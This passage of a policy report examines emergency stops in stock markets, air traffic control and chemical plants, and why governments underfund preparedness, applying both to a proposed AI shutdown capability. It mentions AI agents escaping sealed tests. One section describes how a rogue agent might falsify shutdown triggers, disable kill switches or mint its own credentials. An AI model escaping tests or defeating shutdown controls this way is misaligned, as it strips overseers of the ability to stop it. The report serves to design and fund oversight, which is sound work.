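Common incidents also give little practice with the biggest decisions. Blocking 150 accounts does not prepare someone to withdraw a model from every customer, just as Colonial's experience of stopping single pipelines did not prepare it to restart them all. Urgent work can also crowd out preparation for rare events. A response team with four serious attacks this week will be tempted to postpone a drill for something that has never happened, so somebody has to reserve time for the drill.

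CISA has responded to many real incidents, but this has not protected its budget, and the agency has lost a third of its staff. Many of those who remain are probably well practised, but those who left took their experience with them.

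## Emergency stops in markets, aviation and industrial plants

Stock exchanges, air traffic controllers and chemical plants all have ways to stop operations quickly. Some of these have worked after decades of little or no use, unlike the pandemic stockpiles, which decayed within a few years. Other stops have failed unnoticed or made an emergency worse.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%, and parts of the market stopped working under the volume of selling. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts that a presidential task force concluded exchanges should plan coordinated halts beforehand instead of waiting for chaos and broken systems to stop trading. The exchanges introduced the first such halts, called circuit breakers, a year later.

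A circuit breaker halts all share trading once prices have fallen by a set amount. This gives traders time to find out what is happening and buyers time to place orders. Current American rules measure the fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 pm, a fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. A fall of 20% at any time of day closes the market until the next trading day.

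The exchanges took 24 years to settle on these figures. They first set the thresholds in points. In 1988 the lower threshold was 250 points, a fall of 12%. It was later raised to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that when prices fell that far on 27 October 1997, the fall was only 4.5%. Trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, prices fell far enough in 24 minutes to close the market for the day. Regulators concluded that neither halt had been necessary. The fixed dollar threshold in the House's AI bill could become outdated in a similar way.

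The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds in 1998 and set the lowest at 10%, which turned out to be too high. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered one, because the crash began at 2:32 pm and the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30.

The present thresholds date from 2012, and nobody saw them work until the start of the Covid-19 pandemic:

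| Date in 2020 | Trading halted | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am, one second after opening | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | Down 5.2% |

The market-wide breaker had not halted trading for more than 22 years, but software stopped more than 9,000 shares and funds on time on all four days. Staff at the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index still had to stop trading by hand. They waited for an announcement on a conference call and halted trading about a minute later, after some 4,400 more contracts had been traded.

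Regular testing probably helped. The services that distribute American share prices test the circuit breaker four times a year, and exchanges have to take part at least twice. In 2019, while preparing to rehearse the morning after a full-day closure, the exchanges found they had different plans for reopening. They agreed to follow the opening procedure they use every trading day.

It is less clear that the halts did any good. The working group, whose members came from the exchanges and the industry's regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. According to Investment Executive, the exchanges' trade association also found that selling pressure eased afterwards, though the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened. But both groups were judging their own industry's rules, and nobody knows how prices would have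 moved without a halt. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before the halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them.

### When the stop makes things worse

China introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in its main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Prices fell far enough to close the market on the first day and again on 7 January. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reports that the market closed on 7 January after 13 minutes of trading. That day, prices fell to the 7% threshold about a minute after trading resumed from the 15-minute halt.

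The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. According to Fortune (2016), its spokesman denied that the mechanism was the main reason for the slump but admitted that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Analysts thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. Once the index had fallen 5%, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do so before it fell another two percentage points. In American markets, the first and second halts are six points apart, and the second lasts only 15 minutes.

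Economists call this rush to sell the "magnet effect". In the mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), investors sell as a halt approaches because they do not want to be stuck with shares they cannot sell, and their selling makes the halt more likely. American futures prices from 2013 to 2020 fitted the model, becoming more volatile as the market neared a threshold. The working group found no magnet effect in March 2020, but it looked mainly at whether prices settled near the thresholds rather than whether selling sped up as prices approached them.

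Wang, Kim and colleagues found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that China's trading halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the discovery of fair prices. The trial lasted only four days, and Chinese shares had been volatile before it began. Still, the American halts of 1997 had already shown the danger of setting the threshold for a full-day closure just beyond the threshold for a short pause.

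An AI shutdown could cause a similar rush. If customers learned that a one-hour suspension was usually followed by a withdrawal lasting weeks, they would hurry to run as much work as possible when the hour ended. Officials could reduce this danger by promising essential users a substitute. A developer whose model was close to a published limit might also stop looking for problems that could push it over. Officials could make this less likely by basing shutdown orders on direct evidence that developers would have to report, such as unauthorised access to a network.

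### Clearing the sky

During the Cold War, American planners prepared to clear the country's airspace if Soviet bombers attacked. The plan, later named SCATANA, would have grounded civilian aircraft and turned off the radio beacons that an enemy could use to navigate. The armed forces rehearsed a grounding once a year from 1960 to 1962. Airlines had more than two months' notice of the largest exercise, which cancelled 2,900 flights. There is no public record of another field test before 2001, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001).

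A false alarm set the plan in motion on 9 November 1979, when somebody mistook a computer simulation tape for a real attack. Controllers in one region prepared to ground all civilian aircraft, but staff found the mistake and cancelled the order within six minutes.

On 11 September 2001, a manager at the air traffic command centre in Virginia asked Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) headquarters whether to stop all take-offs. The 9/11 Commission found that the command centre gave the order itself at 9:25 am, while executives were still discussing it. At 9:42, its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon and ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. According to Humphries's *Decisions Decisions*, it was his first day in the job. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, most within a few hours.

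Staff improvised nearly all of this. Their actions closely resembled the procedures in SCATANA, but FAA officials probably did not know the plan existed and retrieved it from the archives only later, as AIN (2007) reports. Staff succeeded because the order, though unprecedented, consisted of familiar tasks. Controllers landed about 40,000 flights on a normal weekday. Canada also helped by taking 120 flights inbound from overseas.

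The old plan was more useful for the restart. The military command responsible for North American air defence announced that "Scatana is not implemented" but that it would use the plan's priority codes to decide who could fly. *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation* (Scott, 2002) describes how a small office of reservists and FAA specialists applied the codes. For about three days, the office screened every flight request except those for military, police, medical and firefighting flights. The Treasury, for example, requested 200 flights to distribute $25 billion in cash.

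Restarting flights took much longer than stopping them, as with the restart at Colonial Pipeline. Airlines could resume flying on 13 September, but only from airports that had passed an 11-point security check. A week after the attacks, 60% of commercial flights had resumed.

The government has since replaced SCATANA with the *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (2006), part of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the plan, a named military commander can restrict flights after consulting the transport and homeland security departments. If there is time, the commander should first seek the defence secretary's approval. Every year, each control centre must review its plan for landing aircraft. The commander's staff must also test the system at least yearly, timing how long the order takes to reach every facility. The tests may not ground any aircraft, which is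 sensible because controllers already have plenty of practice at landing planes and mainly need practice at receiving the order.

### How a dormant system fails unnoticed

Chemical plants have emergency stops that may sit idle for years. Suppose a valve is designed to close and cut off the supply if the pressure in a tank rises too high. If a fault makes the valve close unnecessarily, the plant stops and staff notice at once. But if the valve rusts open, everything looks normal until it has to close.

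The chance of such a hidden fault grows until somebody tests the system, as the guidance from HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, the British safety regulator's instructions to its inspectors, explains. If hidden faults appear at a constant rate λ, the chance that the valve has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). An emergency could come at any moment between tests, so engineers average this chance over the whole interval, following the definition in Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*. With a time T between tests, the result is

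average chance of failure on demand = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

When λT is small, this is roughly λT/2, the shortcut given in Control Global's *SIS*. If the fault rate is 10% a year, the exact formula gives:

| Time between tests | Average chance of failure | Chance just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| One year | 5% | 10% |
| Five years | 21% | 39% |
| Ten years | 37% | 63% |

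These figures are correct only if each test finds every fault and staff repair it immediately. HSE's inspectors have seen inadequate tests. Some equipment, such as a canister of explosion-suppressing powder, cannot be tested without destroying it, and other parts cannot be tested while the plant is running. If a yearly test could find only 70% of the faults, the average chance of failure over ten years would rise from 5% to about 17%, because the undetected faults would accumulate.

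AI controls probably develop hidden faults much faster than valves do, since companies keep changing their software and passwords. If the rate were 10% a month, the average chance of failure from such faults would be about 5% with monthly tests and 42% with yearly tests. In the invented example, a shutdown capability in good order worked half the time, so testing it only once a year would lower its chance of success to 29%. Testing it every two years would lower the chance to 19%, below the roughly 23% needed to justify its cost.

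### Which features an AI shutdown could copy

Feldgoise and colleagues point to industrial safety systems as an established form of kill switch. The stops that have lasted have several features in common with one another, though no system relies on all of them equally:

| | Stock markets | US airspace | Industrial plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Automatic, at a published fall in prices | A person decides | Automatic, at a set sensor reading |
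| Owner | The exchanges, under common rules | A military commander | The plant's operator |
| Tests | Four a year | At least one a year | At a fixed interval |
| Restart | Auctions like those that open each trading day | Flights return in order of priority | Staff repair the fault first |
| Everyday practice | Daily auctions | Daily landings | Little, so tests matter more |

AI companies could copy automatic triggers for small, reversible stops. Software could pause an agent whenever it uses a password that is not on the company's list or reaches the internet from a sealed test. OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a sealed test on 26 May, and an automatic pause would have acted 54 days before staff began stopping the tests. Withdrawing a whole model is harder to automate, because no measure of AI danger is as widely accepted as the S&P 500 is for share prices. The working group found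 no completely independent backup for calculating even that index, and AI monitoring that depends on an agent's own logs has a worse version of this problem.

Naming the person responsible for deciding on a shutdown takes almost no time or money. The command centre in Virginia acted on its own initiative in 2001, but a more cautious manager might have waited for headquarters. Giving the engineer on call written permission to pause an agent would avoid that risk.

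Legislators or regulators could require shutdown tests and have companies run them jointly, as exchanges do. A joint test with developers, cloud companies and large customers could reveal that one of them still depends on someone hearing about the shutdown on a conference call, or that their restart plans are incompatible.

Officials could draw up a priority list for the restart, like the one for aircraft. Hospitals and people repairing software under attack might get a withdrawn model back first, with restrictions, and ordinary chat users last. In June, partners who were using Mythos 5 for such repairs waited two weeks to regain access. To restore access in this order, Anthropic would have to identify the customers in each group in advance.

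Everyday use can keep staff practiced in the ordinary steps of a shutdown, as daily landings did for air traffic controllers. Companies can then save their drills for steps that routine incidents don't involve, such as verifying a government order or stopping every copy of a model at once.

Exchanges adopted the 2012 thresholds for market halts as a temporary pilot and extended its expiry date to October 2020 and then to October 2021, according to a filing published by the SEC, the American securities regulator. Renewal went more smoothly than it has for the cyber information-sharing law, probably because the exchanges needed a regulator's agreement rather than a vote in Congress. A shutdown law could likewise let a regulator renew the technical rules, while Congress kept control of the power to issue orders.

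### A stop that something is trying to defeat

These systems mostly deal with dangers that don't try to evade them, such as falling share prices or an overheating tank. A rogue AI agent might falsify the reading that should trigger a shutdown, or disable the control beforehand. The formula for hidden faults would then be misleading, because it assumes that faults occur at random. A switch that passed its test yesterday could fail today because the agent found and disabled it overnight.

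The grounding of aircraft in 2001 did involve an adversary, and it shows that such an order works only on those who obey it. When the order was given at 9:42, three of the four hijacked planes had crashed. The fourth, United 93, had stopped responding normally to controllers at 9:28 and flew on towards Washington. The order cleared thousands of harmless aircraft from the sky, which made any others easier to spot, and it may have prevented further hijackings. But it could not make the one plane known to be dangerous land. An order to every AI company to pause its agents would have the same weakness.

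Industrial safety systems have faced deliberate attacks too. In 2017 hackers installed the Triton malware on the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers detected an internal fault and shut the plant down, and investigators then found the malware. The attack failed because engineers had designed the controllers to stop the plant if the controllers themselves malfunctioned.

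AI companies could apply this principle by giving agents passwords that expire every hour unless a separate monitor renews them. An agent that disabled the monitor would lose its access within an hour, so this method would be harder to defeat than a switch that works only when somebody can send it a signal. However, it would interrupt legitimate work whenever the monitor broke down, and it would not stop an agent that had created its own passwords.

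In many AI incidents, the agent may not resist being shut down. OpenAI's account of the July escape, for example, mentions no resistance when the company ended the tests. Ordinary emergency stops would be enough in such cases if somebody noticed the problem in time. To prepare for an agent that does resist, companies would need to test their emergency stops against a skilled team that tries to keep the agent running, much as Anthropic tested its monitoring with simulated attacks.

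## Studies of why voters and governments underfund preparedness

Drills, tests and trained staff need funding every year, including the many years without an emergency. Elected politicians make most of these funding decisions, and they have cut programmes as different as California's mobile hospitals and America's cyber agency. Research on elections suggests they make such cuts partly because voters reward politicians for helping after a disaster but may give them no credit for preparing before it.

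### Disaster spending and presidential votes

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. It divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

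Because counties differ in many ways that affect how people vote, Healy and Malhotra used a statistical model that compares each county with itself over time. The model also removes nationwide swings and accounts for the damage each county suffered and how it voted last time. When relief in the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in that county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Given the margin of error, any gain from it could have been at most about 15% as large as the gain from relief.

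The study tested several explanations for the difference. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one president's term, which counts against the explanation that they credit slow projects to the wrong president. Larger projects, which voters were more likely to notice, won no more votes than smaller ones. The type of payment did matter, since relief won votes only when it went directly to recipients such as families and farmers, not when it paid for work such as clearing debris.

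Only 0.4% of preparedness money went directly to individuals, so the study cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness that reached them personally. Voters may care little about preparedness, or they may simply prefer direct payments to public services, both before and after a disaster. Either explanation is a bad sign for public support of a shutdown capability, which would not pay individuals directly.

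### What a dollar of preparedness saved

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the increase saved $49.4 million. It cost $6.7 million, so each dollar spent saved $7.37. Flood defences also keep working after that cycle ends, and the researchers put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, assuming 4% interest and 6% wear a year.

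The well-known $15 figure is imprecise. The study's standard error implies a range of about $3 to $27, although even $3 would be a good return. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less if governments had already chosen the most urgent ones. But it counts only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved would be an extra benefit.

Nobody can apply the $15 figure to AI, because there have been no AI emergencies in which to compare places that prepared with places that did not.

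The study's findings about voters are easier to apply. Spending one more dollar per person on preparedness would have cost $291 million in 2000, close to the $300 million a year needed to maintain the shutdown capability in the invented example. If voters had rewarded preparedness spending as they did relief spending, that extra dollar per person would have gained the president's party about 0.22 percentage points of the vote. Voters did not reward it that way, so a president had little electoral reason to spend the money.

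### Do voters want prevention?

Studies in Europe have found similar behaviour. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) examined French municipalities where the mayor sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans significantly reduced the harm disasters did to local budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for the plans. After the Elbe flooded in 2002, the German government sent soldiers and money, and the governing Social Democrats gained about seven percentage points in the affected areas.

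Healy and Malhotra inferred voters' preferences from election results, without asking them. But people can want prevention without voting for the politician who provides it. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that Short and co-authors found that Americans support prevention and vote for candidates who put it ahead of relief. They also studied referendums, where voters decide on a measure directly.

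The two findings are compatible. A voter in a referendum knows what the money is for. In a presidential election, the same voter has many other issues to consider and may not know that a levee exists, who paid for it or whether it works.

Survey experiments can distinguish between some of these explanations. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. According to Georgia Tech, the median split among voters who answered a question like this was 48% for preparedness and 52% for relief. The government spends a far smaller share on preparedness.

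People who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else, but patient people were. Bechtel and Mannino also described a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage, and told respondents at random that it would cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Information about what preparedness costs and how well it works changed support in both parties, and changed it as much among people who had been through disasters as among those who hadn't. Supporters of a shutdown capability might therefore persuade more people by saying what it costs and how long a shutdown takes in a drill than by describing the July escapes again.

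Limited evidence suggests that voters also reward prevention they can see. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million. Local businesses and residents helped plan how to use the money. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck one of the areas the programme had helped to prepare.

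### Panic and neglect

Health officials describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. The World Health Organization and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The board warned about this cycle in September 2019, three months before the first known cases of Covid-19 appeared.

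American budgets show the pattern. Federal grants to prepare hospitals for emergencies grew after the attacks of 2001, then fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $265 million in 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. In late 2014 Congress approved $5.4 billion of emergency money for Ebola. In February 2016, as the Zika virus spread, President Obama asked for $1.9 billion, and Congress took until September to approve $1.1 billion. In the meantime, officials moved more than $500 million from Ebola work to the Zika response.

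A government can spend less on preparedness without neglecting it, because some expenses, such as buying a warehouse, occur only once. But hospitals have to train new staff every year, so halving their grants probably did reduce readiness. Cutting funding for a shutdown capability would also reduce readiness, because the capability depends on trained staff too.

### When successful prevention looks like waste

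Successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. People often call this the prevention paradox, though epidemiologists use that name for something else. The usual example is the year-2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion finding and fixing the fault. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

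The Year 2000 computer bug did cause failures. An American intelligence system could not use information from some spy satellites for several hours, and a laboratory computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Without repairs, the bug would have caused many more failures.

However, countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems. They may have depended less on old computers, or benefited from repairs that foreign companies had already made. Or American organisations may have fixed many things that could have waited. Although nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was wasted, the repairs were probably worthwhile in power stations and banks but excessive in some small offices.

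The paradox therefore makes it hard to criticize bad spending as well as good. An official who buys a useless AI shutdown switch can cite ten years without an emergency as proof that it works. Published shutdown times from drills, and a yearly count of how many deployed agents each company had paused and why, would help voters and auditors judge, without waiting for a catastrophe, whether a company can shut its systems down.

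### When one office pays and another benefits

A politician may also refuse to pay for prevention because the savings go to someone else. After a major disaster, the US government normally pays at least 75% of the cost of repairing public buildings and roads. Suppose a city could spend $10 million on a flood wall that would prevent $20 million of such damage. The country as a whole would gain $10 million. But the federal government would have paid $15 million of the repair bill, so the city would be spending $10 million to save itself $5 million.

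A federal grant for 75% of the wall would solve the problem, because the city would then pay $2.5 million to save $5 million. Such grants exist, but there is not enough money for every city that wants one.

AI companies face a similar choice. A developer pays for monitoring and drills, but many of the benefits go to the hospitals, banks and software platforms that an escaped agent might attack. An escape could also damage the developer's reputation and lead to lawsuits, so the developer has some reason to prepare, but probably less than the public would want. Similarly, a homeland security department might pay for a response team that mainly saves money for the health department.

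People do sometimes pay to protect others. In 2006 California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, mostly in the Central Valley. The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, which would get little direct protection from it. Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans the year before, and the supporters' ballot argument opened with that disaster.

### Polls on AI and off switches

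Americans are worried about AI, but polls provide little evidence of what they would pay for. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, and Politico published the poll that month. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. The question was about AI that would "someday destroy humanity", according to Klaassen and Frazier, so it did not measure whether people feared an emergency soon.

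AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, includes the question most closely related to a shutdown capability. The table compares that question with others from 2026, including two from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Question | Month | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should the most powerful AI systems have a guaranteed off switch? | June | 86% agree, 6% disagree |
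| Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | June | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Is AI "good enough", so that development should pause, or should it continue? | September | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Should companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | September | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| What should companies do about the pace of development? (four options) | September | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

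The 86% figure is weaker evidence of public support for an off switch than it looks. People tend to agree with survey statements, and this statement did not mention a cost, a mechanism or who would control the switch. The survey also ended on 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, so respondents had not yet seen officials make a company withdraw a model.

In the same survey, 57% preferred banning a local data centre to having one without AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the alternative included safeguards. Polls on pausing AI vary just as widely. Nine months before the July escapes, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. Politico found less support even after the escapes, but worded its question differently. Common Dreams reports that in another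 September poll, of more than 1,300 likely voters, over two-thirds backed a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

Quinnipiac asked Americans both before and after the escapes whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports, and in September 53% did. The events of the summer evidently did not change this general attitude, though they may have changed opinions about rogue agents. Even in September, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% were more worried about the agents.

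The public may find it hardest to agree on who should have the power to shut down AI systems. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Many people therefore want a way to shut AI down but distrust the companies and the president most likely to use it.

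A better poll would give people a fixed budget, as Bechtel and Mannino did, and ask how much of it should go to shutdown drills instead of hospitals or cyber defence. It would also ask whether they would still want the power to shut down AI systems to exist if the president they liked least could use it.

### Why support may fade after a shock

In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The comparison exaggerates the fall, because the first survey counted two priorities per person and the second only one. Some residents may have stopped naming flood protection because repairs were under way. But a fall that large probably reflects some loss of interest.

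Preparedness work can slow down while the danger remains. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a project to improve the city's defences. The expected completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005. Healy and Malhotra found that recent disaster damage did not significantly increase preparedness spending across all the counties they studied.

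Attention can also lead governments to spend on the wrong kind of preparation. Healy and Malhotra write that governments may have spent too much on airport security after 2001 because travellers could see it. Politicians who respond to an AI escape may likewise prefer a visible "kill switch" to an accurate list of passwords, even if the list would do more good.

Legislators acting in the months after an incident would do better to pass measures that continue after public attention fades. Several kinds of measures are meant to do this, but their records are mixed.

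### Money and duties that outlast attention

In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of Project BioShield, so that drug companies would know the government could pay for the treatments it asked them to develop. Congress later moved some of the money to other health programmes, but the fund was still buying treatments when the ten years ended. Congress then funded the programme one year at a time, and in 2014 it received $255 million, less than half the original yearly average.

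Congress can cut a long-term fund that an earlier Congress set up. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act created a Prevention and Public Health Fund that was to receive $15 billion over ten years. Less than two years later, Congress cut $6.25 billion from its future funding to help pay doctors who treat Medicare patients. Signed contracts may offer better protection, because a government that breaks one usually has to pay compensation.

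A legal duty can keep preparations in place without governments having to decide on them each year. Since the oil crisis of the 1970s, members of the International Energy Agency have had to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. They have released oil together several times, including after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But Australia fell below the requirement in 2012 and stayed below it for years, and the agreement has no fines for members that do this. A duty to hold AI shutdown drills would need a penalty that someone is willing to impose.

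Governments could also charge the industry that creates the risk. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear plants have regularly rehearsed emergencies with state and local officials, and FEMA charges the plants' operators for its work on these exercises. This is probably the closest model for AI drills. But industry charges can lapse. Taxes on oil and chemical companies that helped pay to clean up America's worst toxic sites under the Superfund programme expired at the end of 1995. Congress did not vote to restore them until 2021, so ordinary taxpayers paid more in the meantime. An agency that depends on fees from a few AI companies might also hesitate to offend them.

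Independent audits work best when someone is accountable for the results. Before 2000, a congressional subcommittee led by Stephen Horn regularly graded federal departments on their progress with the year-2000 problem. It gave the government as a whole an F in 1998, and the grades improved as the deadline approached. The audits were harder to ignore because departments could not postpone the deadline.

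Airport screening had no such deadline. In 2000 GAO reported that screeners had missed 13% of dangerous test objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987, and did worse when the tests became more realistic. Airlines were responsible for screening and had a reason to keep it cheap. The government took over only after the attacks of September 2001. Problems found in AI audits could also go unfixed until a disaster unless failing a drill had a consequence, such as a limit on running the company's most capable models until it passed.

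Finally, governments can buy things that people will also use outside emergencies. Staff at Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, can convert its underground car park into a 2,000-bed hospital, and they treated Covid-19 patients there in 2020. Everyday use worked less well at a Baltimore vaccine factory. In 2012 the US government began paying the factory's owner, Emergent BioSolutions, to keep capacity ready for a pandemic, with other work expected to keep the factory busy. In 2021 workers there contaminated enough material for up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Their ordinary work had given them little practice at production on that scale.
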